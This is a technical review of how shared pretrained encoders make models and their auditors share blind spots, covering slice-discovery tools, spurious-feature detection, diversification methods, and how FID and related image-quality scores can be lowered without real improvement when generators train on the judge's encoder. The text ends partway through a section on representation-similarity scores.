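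Sharing a pretrained model gave mixed results. In the vision test, two classifiers detected earrings and necklaces in celebrity portraits. H was highest when the researchers trained both from scratch, lower when they trained heads on a frozen CLIP encoder, and lowest when they fine-tuned CLIP. Under the hypothesis, training from scratch should have given the lowest value. The researchers suggest that networks trained only on the portraits learned the same quirks of that dataset, and that CLIP's broader pretraining prevented this.

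For text, they adapted the language model RoBERTa to four classification tasks. Training only the heads again gave a higher H than fine-tuning. A third method, BitFit, trains only the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds, and leaves 99.92% of the parameters unchanged. Its H was about the same as that of full fine-tuning, so the share of unchanged weights is a poor guide to how much two models' failures overlap. The four tasks used unrelated texts, so the test could compare failures only across groups of texts, sorted by the gender of their words.

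*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports correlated errors among models fine-tuned from one base model on different datasets, especially when the datasets were similar. Similar data could produce this correlation even without shared weights.

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) show in *Monoculture Robust Learning* how a shared encoder can increase the overlap between models' errors. Let q be the probability that a model built on a given encoder gets a particular input wrong. If k models share a randomly chosen encoder and their developers fine-tune them independently, all of them fail with probability E[qᵏ], averaged over the possible encoders. If each model has its own randomly chosen encoder, the probability is (E[q])ᵏ, which is never larger. Suppose half of all possible encoders give q = 0.9 for a photo of a cow on a beach, and the other half give q = 0.1.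 Two models with separate encoders both fail 25% of the time, and two that share one both fail 41% of the time. If the shared encoder is bad, repeating only the fine-tuning generally won't solve the problem.

### Frozen auditors and fine-tuned targets

Suppose a team fine-tunes CLIP to tell cows from camels and audits the result with the original, frozen CLIP. The two models will probably respond similarly to anything the fine-tuning photographs did not show. If CLIP confuses animals behind a chain-link fence and none of those photographs had a fence, the auditor may well make the same mistakes as the fine-tuned model.

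The auditor and the target are more likely to differ over features that the photographs did contain. If the team showed cows and camels equally often on grass and sand, the target may rely less on the ground than the auditor does, and the auditor will raise false alarms about cows on beaches. The target may also have learned to rely on a detail that the auditor barely represents, such as the watermark on the camel photographs. A frozen auditor therefore keeps the encoder's faults and is poorly equipped to explain those the target learns in fine-tuning.

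Fine-tuning the auditor as well helps only if its training data differ from the target's. Two copies of CLIP trained separately on the same photographs will both learn that watermarks go with camels. The team would do better to train all of the auditor's layers on photographs in which watermarks are equally common for both animals. Wang and Russakovsky's results suggest that about a thousand photographs could make a large difference. But the team has to suspect the watermark first. If neither set of photographs contains a feature, such as the fence, both models may keep whatever CLIP learned about it in pretraining.

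## How tools that search for spurious features depend on their encoder

A team can use slice discovery tools when it doesn't already suspect a specific feature, such as a watermark, that it could test for directly. These tools take a target model and a labelled dataset, and search for slices (groups of inputs) on which the target often fails. Most of them use an encoder to decide what inputs have in common, so they have trouble finding a group that the encoder doesn't separate from other inputs.

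### From photographs to a named slice

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma et al., 2022) introduces a tool of the same name that embeds the data, sorts it into groups, ranks the groups and describes them in words. To see what can go wrong at each step, suppose a dataset contains 1,000 photographs of cows, 50 of which have a watermark. The target labels all 50 "camel", and it mislabels 50 others the same way for assorted reasons such as blur or an odd angle.

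The tool runs every photograph x through an encoder and keeps the representation z. If the encoder discards information about a watermark, no later step can recover it from z.

The tool then sorts the photographs into groups. Some tools cluster the representations alone, but Domino also uses each photograph's correct label y and the target's prediction ŷ. It assumes that every photograph belongs to one of 25 groups. Within a group, z follows a bell-shaped distribution, and each label and each prediction has a fixed probability. Domino chooses the groups that maximise

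Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ,

where i runs over the photographs and j over the groups. The constant γ, which the researchers set to 10, controls how much the labels and predictions count compared with the representation.

If the encoder represents the watermark, the 50 watermarked cows can form their own group. If it doesn't, Domino can still group the errors together, because they all have the label "cow" and the prediction "camel", but it can't separate the watermarked half from the rest. Domino also reduces large representations to 128 numbers with principal component analysis before grouping the examples, which may remove a feature that the encoder represents only weakly.

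Domino ranks the groups by comparing the labels in each one with the target's predictions. For each class, it takes the absolute difference between the share of photographs with that label and the share with that prediction, then adds up these differences. A group of the 50 watermarked cows would score 2, the maximum, because all are cows and the target classifies none as cows. A tool that clusters by representation alone, with an encoder that ignores the watermark, might spread the errors evenly over many groups. Each group would then have an error rate of about 10% and a score of about 0.2, so none would stand out.

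Domino describes a group by averaging the representations of its examples and subtracting the average for the group's most common class. It then searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one whose text representation best matches the difference. If the encoder does not represent the watermark, the difference contains no information about it. The search still returns the best match, however weak, so the team may receive a plausible description unrelated to the cause.

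### How much the encoder mattered in Domino's tests

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a target trained on it and a known group on which the target did badly. They created these groups in three ways:

- making a subclass rare, so that it formed only 1–10% of its class
- making the label correlate with another attribute
- giving up to 30% of a subclass the wrong label

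Most of the settings used photographs, and the others used chest X-rays or EEG recordings of brain activity. Domino found the known group in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier tools.

The researchers then varied only the tool's encoder. They measured success by precision-at-10, the share of a discovered group's ten most strongly assigned photographs that belong to the known group. The table shows results for simulated targets, whose errors the researchers drew at random, at a higher rate inside the known group.

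| Data | Encoder trained with text | Precision-at-10 | Encoder trained without text | Precision-at-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | CLIP | 0.57 | BiT | 0.48 |
| Chest X-rays | ConVIRT | 0.77 | BiT | 0.70 |
| EEG recordings | CLIP-style EEG encoder | 0.70 | Seizure classifier | 0.53 |

For photographs, a ResNet-50 with random weights scored about 0.34, so even an untrained network separates some groups.

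With real targets, CLIP and BiT did equally well on photographs. Both beat the target's own representation, which several earlier tools had used, by nearly 15 points. This comparison comes closest to measuring how much sharing an encoder hurts a tool, since a tool that uses the target's representation has the target's exact weights. But the targets were small ResNet-18 networks, each trained from scratch on one narrow task, so the gap probably also reflects representations that were worse in general than those of CLIP and BiT.

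The gap was much smaller when the target's errors came from a correlation. Eyuboglu and colleagues explain that a target that relies on a correlated attribute probably represents that attribute. In these settings, a method with no encoder also beat Domino's mixture model on photographs. It sorted the photographs by label and prediction, which works when one correlation causes most errors of a given type. A person still has to look at the sorted photographs to find what they have in common.

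The researchers built the known groups from categories and attributes that people had already labelled. Captions tend to mention these, so the groups favour encoders trained with text. The groups could not include a shortcut based on image compression. Eyuboglu and colleagues ask which errors a tool with biased embeddings might miss, and whether it would find underrepresented groups less often. They also expect CLIP to represent specialised images such as X-rays poorly, so they trained separate encoders for medical data.

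### Using the target's representation or CLIP's

A tool that uses the target's own representation is well placed to find features the target has learned to rely on, such as the watermark. But it will have trouble naming them, because the target usually has no matching text encoder. A person would have to look through the group and notice the watermark.

Such a tool is less suited to finding errors that occur because the target fails to distinguish things. If the target rarely saw calves in training and represents them much like goats, the tool is unlikely to put the misclassified calves in a group of their own. CLIP probably distinguishes calves from goats, since captions mention both, so a tool built on CLIP could find the group and name it.

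If the target is a head on frozen CLIP, the two options are nearly the same and have the same gaps. A team could run one search with the target's representation and another with an unrelated encoder, then compare the groups they find. The watermark should appear in the first search and the calves in the second.

### What changed when researchers swapped the encoder

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, tested a newer tool, MCSD, with three encoders. MCSD links each photograph to the ten photographs with the most similar representations. It then chooses a group of limited size by maximising the target's total loss on the group plus a constant times the number of links inside it. The researchers measure a group's coherence by its manifold compactness, which is the average number of links per photograph within the group. On the same kinds of planted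 groups as Domino's, MCSD's precision-at-10 was 47–61%, compared with 36–53% for Domino.

The target for the swap was a ResNet-50 that detects blond hair in celebrity portraits. A lower accuracy in the table means MCSD found a group on which the target does worse.

| Encoder in MCSD | Accuracy, blond group | Compactness | Accuracy, not-blond group | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 33.8% | 8.09 | 75.7% | 5.54 |
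| CLIP ResNet-50 | 29.3% | 8.77 | 71.7% | 5.38 |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels | 32.8% | 7.22 | 67.0% | 4.75 |
| All portraits in the category | 76.4% | | 98.2% | |

Each encoder produced a coherent group with low accuracy. Yu and colleagues conclude that MCSD works with different encoders. The evidence covers only one dataset, whose errors are easy to group. With CLIP ViT-B/32, the blond group consisted of men, and almost any image encoder distinguishes men from women. The table also doesn't show how many portraits the three groups share.

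Compactness can't reveal features that the encoder misses, because it depends on the encoder's nearest neighbours. Suppose 5% of the photographs have a watermark that the encoder ignores. The ten nearest neighbours of each watermarked photograph would include an average of about 0.5 others with the watermark. The watermarked photographs would therefore score about 0.5, the same as a random 5% of the data, even though a person would see at once what they share.

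### Reading spurious features from a classifier's weights

Domino and MCSD both need examples of the target's errors. If every cow in the available data stands on grass, a target that relies on grass makes no errors for them to group. BEE, a method from *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024), avoids this problem by examining a classifier's weights.

BEE trains a linear layer on a frozen encoder that has a matching text encoder, such as CLIP. The weights for each class start as the text representation of its name, for instance "fire truck". Training moves them towards whatever helps to identify the class in the dataset, which may include things that often accompany a fire truck. Because the weights and the text representations lie in the same space, BEE can check which words the weights have moved towards. For a class k with weights w_k and a concept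 with text representation c, the score is

w_k · c − min over all classes k′ of (w_k′ · c).

A high score means the concept favours this class much more than at least one other class. To get candidate concepts, BEE runs a captioning model on the training images and extracts key phrases from the captions. It then removes phrases related to any of the classes, because a phrase like "ladder truck" would be a legitimate clue to a fire truck.

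Păduraru and colleagues applied BEE to ImageNet, celebrity portraits, Waterbirds (which pairs kinds of birds with land or water backgrounds), online comments and doctors' notes on chest X-rays. They encoded images with CLIP ViT-L/14 and text with mGTE. On Waterbirds they also tried BLIP2, SigLIP 2 and a CLIP model trained on other data. The choice of encoder made little difference for a correlation as visible as land and water. Adding BEE's concepts to CLIP's zero-shot prompts raised accuracy on the worst group of birds from 35.2% to 50.3% when the concepts came from CLIP, and to 49.7% when they came from SigLIP 2.

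The largest effects were on ImageNet. For each of three concepts, the researchers generated 1,000 pictures of an animal with the concept and 1,000 without it, and checked them by hand.

| Animal | Added concept | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | Wrong answer that BEE predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100% | 5.3% | Fire truck, 93.4% |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | American lobster, 37.2% |
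| Mexican hairless dog | Man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | Crossword, 36.6% |

None of the pictures contained the object the classifier wrongly reported. A second subject might lower accuracy by itself, but that would not explain why the classifier called 93.4% of the peafowl pictures fire trucks. The dog results are less clear because more than half of the Bernese mountain dogs with shrimp received some other wrong label. In a smaller test with 40 pictures from another image generator, accuracy on peafowl fell from 100% to 50% when firefighters were present. The effects on doctors' notes were also much smaller. Adding "chest examination" to every note lowered the share of abnormal cases the classifier caught by 2.2%.

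The abstract of *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (ICLR 2026) reports that these spurious features persist after full fine-tuning and transfer to other models. Păduraru and colleagues tested transfer by giving the generated pictures to dozens of other ImageNet classifiers.

| Classifier | Peafowl with firemen | Bernese mountain dog with shrimp |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer on CLIP ViT-L/14 | 5.3% | 10.6% |
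| AlexNet | 4.6% | 23.3% |
| ResNet-50, first version | 30.1% | 54.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | 55.9% | 76.0% |
| ResNet-50, second version | 80.1% | 88.4% |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 98.3% | 88.1% |

All of these classifiers recognised every peafowl without firemen. Păduraru and colleagues take the errors of classifiers unrelated to CLIP as evidence that the associations come more from ImageNet than from the encoder. This seems right for firemen and fire trucks, which appear together in many ImageNet photographs. An auditor can therefore repeat a target's mistake without sharing any of its weights, if both learned from ImageNet. But shared data did not make the mistake inevitable, since the two versions of ResNet-50, which have the same architecture and training categories, differed by 50 points in accuracy on peafowl with firemen. The comparison also put CLIP at a disadvantage, because the researchers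 chose the concepts by examining a classifier built on CLIP.

The evidence on full fine-tuning is mixed, since it seems to have weakened one association and strengthened another. The list includes three RegNet encoders of different sizes, each with two ImageNet classifiers, one that is a linear layer on the frozen encoder and one made by fine-tuning all the layers. On images of peafowl with firemen, the fine-tuned classifiers all scored 99.6%, while the frozen ones scored between 78.3% and 97.2%. On images of Bernese mountain dogs, adding shrimp lowered accuracy by about 20 points for two of the fine-tuned classifiers and by 3 to 14 points for the frozen ones.

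BEE can find a spurious feature only if the captioning model mentions it and the encoder represents it. Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that spurious features based on fine pixel detail can be lost in the encoder's representation. CLIP does retain traces of compression, but BEE would still miss them if no caption mentioned them. The weights could move towards "heavily compressed" without any candidate phrase matching that movement.

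BEE also trains the linear layer it examines. If the target is a different kind of model, BEE shows what a classifier on CLIP would learn from the target's training data, and the team still has to test whether the target learned the same thing.

### Asking a language model what to look for

A tool can also get its candidates from general knowledge instead of from the images. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to list objects and background elements that commonly appear in pictures of, say, a fire hydrant. OWLv2, a detector that finds objects by name, then ranked photographs of fire hydrants by how confidently it detected each candidate, such as a road. *SpurLens* asked the target whether it saw a fire hydrant, and compared its accuracy on the 50 or 100 highest-ranked photographs with its accuracy on the same number of lowest-ranked ones. The same test on photographs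 without fire hydrants checked whether a road made the target report a hydrant that wasn't there.

The targets were chatbots that accept images. On COCO's everyday photographs, Qwen3.5-9B recognised objects 96.9% of the time when the most influential candidate was present and 86.4% when it was absent. The figures for GPT-4o-mini were 88.0% and 67.6%. The presence of the most influential candidate also raised Qwen3.5-9B's rate of reporting absent objects from 0.3% to 6.8%.

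These gaps are probably somewhat larger than the candidates' true effects. For each object, the researchers kept the candidate with the largest gap, which favours candidates that scored high by chance. However, a comparison with random rankings indicated that the gaps were not due to chance alone. Photographs of a fire hydrant away from a road may also be harder for other reasons, such as poor light.

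SpurLens does not need an encoder to group the images, but it can only find what GPT-4 proposes and OWLv2 detects. People agreed with OWLv2 on whether a candidate was present in about 93% of the COCO photographs they checked and 89% of those from ImageNet. For 20 pairs of objects and candidates, gaps calculated from people's labels had a correlation of 0.99 with the gaps SpurLens calculated. SpurLens is reliable partly because it filters out candidates that are hard to detect. For example, GPT-4 and two other language models all proposed sunlight for pictures of howler monkeys, but SpurLens discards sunlight because it has no clear outline, so a target that relied on sunlight would pass this audit. Hosseini and colleagues say they aimed for precision rather than completeness.

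They also checked whether the results depend on GPT-4 by generating candidates with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-72B. They used a text encoder to measure how similar each one was to the closest candidate on GPT-4's list. Between 42% and 52% were nearly equivalent to that candidate, and 62% to 69% were at least closely related. The researchers conclude that using GPT-4 did not introduce significant bias.

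The overlap shows that the lists are fairly reproducible, but the models might also leave out the same things, since they were trained on similar text. None of them is likely to list a photographer's watermark as something that commonly appears with cows. Still, about a third of the other two models' candidates had no close match on GPT-4's list, so combining lists would widen the search.

### Training several classifiers that disagree

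If every cow in the training data stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier can rely on either the animal or the ground. Diversification methods try to find both kinds of classifier. They train K classifiers, h₁ to h_K, to fit the training labels while disagreeing on a second, unlabelled collection, by minimising

Σₖ L(hₖ) + α · (average agreement between pairs on the unlabelled photographs),

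where L is the usual training loss and α sets the importance of disagreement. The unlabelled collection should include some unusual photographs, such as cows on a beach. If the classifiers disagree about these, a person can look at them and realise that the training data don't settle whether to use the animal or the ground.

DivDis, one such method, trains several linear heads on one shared encoder. If the encoder is frozen and records only the ground, every head that fits the training data will classify a cow on a beach as a camel. A second method, D-BAT, trains a separate model for each classifier, one after another.

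*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested both methods with several architectures and types of pretraining. One dataset was a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird during training. The other, Office-Home, contains 65 kinds of objects in different visual styles. The researchers scored each method by its most accurate classifier, as if someone had already picked it out.

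Performance depended heavily on the pretrained model. The best and second-best models differed by 10 to 20 percentage points, and no model was best on both datasets. ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of performance. The model with the third-highest ImageNet accuracy, a vision transformer pretrained with DINO, failed completely with DivDis on both datasets.

Adding classifiers did not close the gap. With the second-best model on Waterbirds, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy was 57.1% with either two or five classifiers, while DivDis scored 49.4% with two and 48.4% with five. Benoit and colleagues also prove that disagreement alone does not ensure accuracy. For n test photographs and two classes, there can be 2n − 1 classifiers where every pair disagrees on at least half of the photographs and none gets more than half right. The classifiers therefore need some built-in tendency to use the right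 features, and much of that comes from the architecture and pretraining.

The results also depended on the unlabelled photographs. D-BAT worked best when the spurious feature always pointed to the wrong answer in them, and DivDis worked best when the feature was unrelated to the answer. With less suitable photographs, accuracy fell by up to 30 points. An auditor who doesn't know the spurious feature can't easily choose photographs that meet either condition.

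Benoit and colleagues suggest that future methods could give each classifier a different architecture and different pretraining. D-BAT could do this with little change because its classifiers are already separate models, but DivDis would have to give up its shared encoder.

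## An image-quality score that shared its training data with the generators it judged

Measuring how much an auditor gains from different pretraining is hard without a full list of the target's faults. Image generators are easier targets to study because people can see when a generated face is distorted. Researchers can therefore compare the auditor, an automatic quality score, with human judgement and with the same score computed from other encoders.

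### Fréchet Inception Distance

The standard score for nearly a decade has been Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. To compute it, a researcher runs a large set of real images and a large set of generated ones, usually 50,000 of each, through Inception-v3, a convolutional network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The layer just before the category scores gives 2,048 numbers per image. The researcher then calculates the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of these numbers for the real images (r) and the generated ones (g), and compares them:

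FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^{1/2}).

Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one feature, the formula reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. If the feature has mean 5 and standard deviation 2 in the real images, and mean 4 and standard deviation 1 in the generated ones, the distance is 1 + 1 = 2. Lower scores are better. A score of zero means the two sets have the same mean and covariance in Inception's features, which does not guarantee the images look alike.

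ImageNet has no category for people or faces. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi et al., 2022) points out that Inception's training did not reward it for keeping information that doesn't help to name one of ImageNet's categories. The features FID uses are only one linear layer away from the category scores, so they correspond closely to the categories.

To find out which parts of a picture affect FID most, the researchers added one generated face at a time to a set of 49,999 others and measured how sensitive the score was to each region of the added picture. The most influential regions were mostly outside the face and matched whatever ImageNet category the network had predicted, such as "seat belt", "bow tie" or "mortarboard". For generated cats, the influential regions were mostly on the animal, because ImageNet has several categories of cat.

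### Lowering FID without better faces

If FID depends mainly on ImageNet categories, a set of faces could score better just by containing the right number of seat belts. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested this with the face generator StyleGAN2, without changing the generator itself. They generated 250,000 faces, gave each one a weight, and adjusted the weights to minimise FID. They then drew 50,000 of them at random, using the weights as probabilities.

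FID fell 66.4%, from 5.30 to 1.78. The researchers saw no clear improvement in the pictures, although a real improvement of that size would be obvious to anyone who looked at them. Distorted faces were about as common among those with the highest weights as among those with the lowest. The researchers then scored the same selection with three other encoders and repeated the experiment with generated cats, cars, places and dogs.

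| Encoder | Architecture | Pretrained on | Fall in score, faces | Fall in score, other four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Convolutional | ImageNet labels | 66.4% | 42.2–72.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | ImageNet labels | 37.0% | 17.1–41.8% |
| SwAV | ResNet-50 | ImageNet photographs without labels | 12.7% | 5.8–16.7% |
| CLIP | Vision transformer | Captioned web images | 4.3% | 4.9–11.1% |

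ResNet-50 has a different architecture from Inception but was trained on the same photographs and labels, and its score showed more than half of the false improvement. SwAV has the same architecture as ResNet-50 and was trained on the same photographs, but without labels, and its score fell only about a third as much as ResNet-50's. In this experiment, changing the objective therefore gave more protection than changing the architecture. The effect of new data is harder to isolate because CLIP differs from Inception in architecture, objective and data. CLIP was also not always the least affected. On cats, its score fell by 10.7% and SwAV's by 9.4%.

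The percentages are only roughly comparable because each encoder's score has its own sensitivity and its own lowest realistic value. That value is above zero, since even two sets of real photographs differ slightly. The same StyleGAN2 faces scored 5.30 with one software version of Inception-v3 and 3.69 with another. CLIP's 4.3% could also reflect a small real improvement.

Changing the formula but keeping the encoder did not help. Kernel Inception Distance (KID) compares Inception's features in a different way, and it fell by 87.5% on the same selection of faces. *What FID Hides* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which researchers adjusted the pixels of 512 images until FID was 24.7, lower than the 58.6 they measured between two sets of real images. (Sets this small always give high scores.) The adjusted images were unrecognisable, yet KID was close to zero. Another statistic, ZID,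 clearly separated them from real images. The features apparently still contained evidence that something was wrong, but FID missed it because it uses only the mean and covariance.

### A generator trained on ImageNet features

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues set out to fool FID, but a generator's developers might fool it by accident. StyleGAN2 is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator makes pictures and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The generator improves by learning to fool the discriminator.

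In *Projected GANs Converge Faster*, Sauer, Chitta and colleagues (2021) gave the discriminator features from a frozen, pretrained network instead of pictures, so the generator learns to match real photographs only in those features. They chose EfficientNet-Lite1, another ImageNet classifier, and avoided Inception because they expected it to correlate with FID.

Their Projected GAN, which uses a generator called FastGAN, scored 3.08 on faces after training on at most 10 million images, compared with 7.32 for a version of StyleGAN2 (lower is better). But when the researchers showed 28 participants pairs of sheets, each with nine pictures from one source, and asked which sheet was more realistic, StyleGAN2's faces took 32% of all wins and Projected GAN's took 5%. Real photographs took 61%.

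Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared the two designs again, this time with a StyleGAN2 whose FID was about the same as Projected GAN's. Projected GAN's faces were visibly more distorted. Consistent with this, the Fréchet distance computed from CLIP's features was about 40% lower for StyleGAN2. They conclude that the discriminator's pretrained network leaked ImageNet features into the generator, which lowered its FID without making its faces more realistic.

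In the original comparison, however, participants preferred StyleGAN2's faces to Projected GAN's. Sauer and colleagues also computed a CLIP-based distance, which ranked Projected GAN higher (7.55 against 10.3, where lower is better). A score based on SwAV and one that uses no neural network gave the same ranking. The CLIP result is compatible with the earlier one, because Projected GAN's distance was 58% lower than StyleGAN2's with Inception but only 27% lower with CLIP. If the two models had equal FIDs, StyleGAN2 could well have the lower CLIP distance.

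### How much did shared pretraining explain?

The two systems differed in more than pretraining. An ordinary FastGAN, which has no pretrained network in its discriminator, took only 2% of the wins for realistic faces. Much of the distortion may therefore come from the generator's design. If so, shared pretraining would explain only why FID failed to penalise the distortion.

An experiment by Sauer and colleagues on pictures of churches counts against the idea that sharing ImageNet labels with Inception is the main way to a low FID. They trained the same generator with different networks in the discriminator. FID was 4.40 with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels and 3.80 with one trained as part of CLIP. If shared labels were the main factor, the ImageNet-trained network should have given the lower FID. Results also differed widely between networks that had both learned ImageNet's categories,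 with an FID of 1.65 for EfficientNet-Lite1 and 12.38 for a large vision transformer.

Faces were also an unusually bad case. Across all ten datasets in the study, Projected GAN had 25% of the wins for realism and StyleGAN2 had 15%, which matches FID's ranking. ImageNet has no category for faces but has many for animals, and people preferred Projected GAN's dogs by a wide margin.

EfficientNet and Inception share training data and a pretraining objective, but no weights. The case suggests that a score can favour a model even when their networks have no weights in common, though it can't show how much worse the bias would be if the weights were identical.

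### DINOv2 replaces Inception

In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger human study, in which more than 1,000 paid participants judged whether individual pictures were real or produced by one of 41 generators. Participants found diffusion models, which build a picture by gradually removing noise, the most realistic on most datasets, but FID consistently ranked them below GANs. ConvNeXt, a newer and larger classifier trained on more categories, had similar problems to Inception. CLIP concentrated on a few main objects, and the researchers attribute this to captions that leave out texture and fine detail. They recommended replacing Inception with DINOv2 ViT-L/14, which captured both the important objects and the structure of the whole picture.

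Researchers have partly followed this advice. *GPIC* (2026), which introduces a large image dataset for training generators, uses DINOv2 ViT-L/14 as the default encoder for its Fréchet distance. *What Visual Generators Need from Teachers* (2026) reports FID alongside CMMD, a score based on CLIP. *Fréchet Wavelet Distance* (2023) uses no pretrained encoder, and tests Projected GAN because of that model's ImageNet weights. But FID remains the dominant score, according to *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026). Many recent generators get better FID scores than real photographs do. ImageNet's validation images score 1.68 against its training images, and some generators score below 1.2, although people can still tell their pictures from real ones.

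Meanwhile, developers have started training generators with DINOv2. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes REPA, a method that speeds up a diffusion model's training by aligning its internal representations with DINOv2's features, patch by patch. Zheng and colleagues' generator works in the space of DINOv2's frozen features. If researchers score such generators with DINOv2, the evaluator and the generator share an encoder's weights, or nearly do, and so are more closely related than EfficientNet and Inception were.

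### Training and scoring with the same encoder

Yang and colleagues tested most directly whether this recreates the problem. They further trained one pretrained generator to minimise the Fréchet distance in a single encoder's features, then scored the result with six encoders. They divided each distance by the same encoder's distance for real validation images, so real images score 1 with every encoder. The table has a row for each version of the generator and a column for each encoder that scored it.

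| Trained on | Inception | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP 2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1.98 | 1.93 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 |
| Inception | 0.48 | 1.26 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.98 | 0.34 | 4.93 | 7.48 | 17.38 | 19.66 |
| DINOv2 | 2.91 | 2.14 | 2.11 | 10.88 | 16.92 | 15.83 |
| MAE | 3.83 | 1.92 | 5.30 | 1.11 | 14.44 | 13.19 |
| SigLIP 2 | 4.60 | 2.69 | 4.27 | 9.09 | 3.61 | 10.84 |

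Under each encoder used in training, the generator trained on that encoder scored best. Training on DINOv2 lowered the DINOv2 score, where lower is better, by 79%, but the CLIP score by only 32%. That generator ranks first of the five under DINOv2, third under CLIP, and last under MAE among the four not trained on MAE. Switching to DINOv2 as the judge has therefore not removed the advantage of training on the judge's encoder.

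But much of the improvement was real. Yang and colleagues report that training on any of the encoders made the pictures look better, and that DINOv2, MAE and SigLIP 2 gave objects better structure than Inception did. Training on Inception gave the weakest result on the CLIP-based score, which fell by just 10%. FID also had errors in the opposite direction, getting worse when the generator trained on DINOv2, MAE or SigLIP 2 even though the pictures improved.

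Training a generator on either Inception or ConvNeXt improved its score on the other by at least a third, while training on DINOv2 or SigLIP 2 made both scores worse. This resembles what Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found with ResNet-50. Like Inception, this version of ConvNeXt is convolutional and was trained on ImageNet's labels (in its last training stage), so the comparison can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the architecture.

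### When optimisation goes too far

The gap between scores from the judge's encoder and those from other encoders can widen as training continues. In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on Inception's Fréchet distance. Between 50,000 and 75,000 steps, its score under Inception improved by 29.4%, while its score under CLIP became 8.5% worse. They also froze a different generator and searched for a single noise pattern that would lower FID when added to all its pictures. The pattern they found lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56, even though it was plainly visible. Yang and colleagues optimised a generator on Inception-based scores with a learning rate 100 times their usual one. Its FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09, but its pictures had unnatural colours and obvious flaws, and its average score across the six encoders worsened from 13.70 to 50.66.

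In *Generate in Reconstruction Space, Match in Semantic Space*, Van Assel, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) trained generators from scratch to match real images in the features of a separate vision transformer, which had itself learned to imitate either Inception or DINOv3, a newer member of the DINO family. The Inception version had a better FID than a version trained on one type of MAE features (4.88 against 6.66), but its pictures were clearly worse, and so was its CLIP-based distance (78.19 against 25.87). The DINOv3 version, by contrast, had the best CLIP-based distance of all, 17.07, but did not come first even on the DINOv3 score. The researchers left DINOv2 out of their main comparison because it belongs to the same family as DINOv3.

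Sharing an encoder doesn't always produce a false winner. REPA is a milder form of sharing because it uses DINOv2 to guide training but doesn't optimise the evaluation score. Gao and colleagues report results for SiT, a diffusion model, with and without REPA. The average score from ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP was 34% lower with REPA, and their figures imply that the average from Inception, MAE and SigLIP 2 was 37% lower. If REPA mainly exploited DINOv2's blind spots, the group containing DINOv2 should have improved more. However, the average could still hide a disproportionate gain on DINOv2, and the two systems also used different sampling settings.

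### Keeping some encoders for evaluation only

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues advised developers who use ImageNet pretraining to confirm any improvement with an encoder that had not been trained on ImageNet. The 2026 equivalent is to train a generator with some encoders and evaluate it with others. Gao and colleagues and *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) both train with SigLIP 2, Inception and MAE, and evaluate with ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP. For one small generator in *AdvFD*, this training lowered the average score by 84% on the training encoders and by 62% on the held-out ones. Scores from the training encoders alone would have overstated the improvement, but most of it carried over to the held-out encoders.

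Gao and colleagues also tried to reduce the gap by adding an encoder that starts as a copy of Inception and trains alongside the generator to find the remaining differences between generated and real images. With a larger generator, this lowered the average score on the held-back encoders from 5.46 to 3.20. Adding a frozen copy of Inception instead made the results worse, so the benefit came from continued training, not from having one more encoder.

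The held-back encoders are less independent than they seem. ConvNeXt, like Inception, was trained on ImageNet's labels. CLIP, like SigLIP 2, was trained to match images with text, and SigLIP 2's training also used part of DINOv2's method. In the table from Yang and colleagues, the generator trained on SigLIP 2 has the best CLIP score, which could mean that its pictures are the best or that the two encoders miss similar faults. Specialised fields have fewer alternatives. *HistoFID* (2026) scores generated pathology images with five encoders made for microscope images, four of which were trained by DINOv2's method.

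## What similarity scores reveal about shared blind spots

To find an encoder that differs from the target's, a team could compare several candidates with the target's encoder and choose the least similar. Researchers have proposed dozens of scores for comparing encoders. Most measure whether two encoders arrange the same inputs in the same way. They don't measure shared blind spots, which are changes to an input that neither encoder registers.

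### Two common scores

Linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA, became popular after *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) used it to compare neural networks. A researcher runs n inputs through both encoders and collects the representations in two matrices, X and Y, with one row per input. After subtracting each column's average, the researcher calculates

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

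where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a representation or multiplying it by a constant makes no difference, and the two encoders can output different numbers of features.

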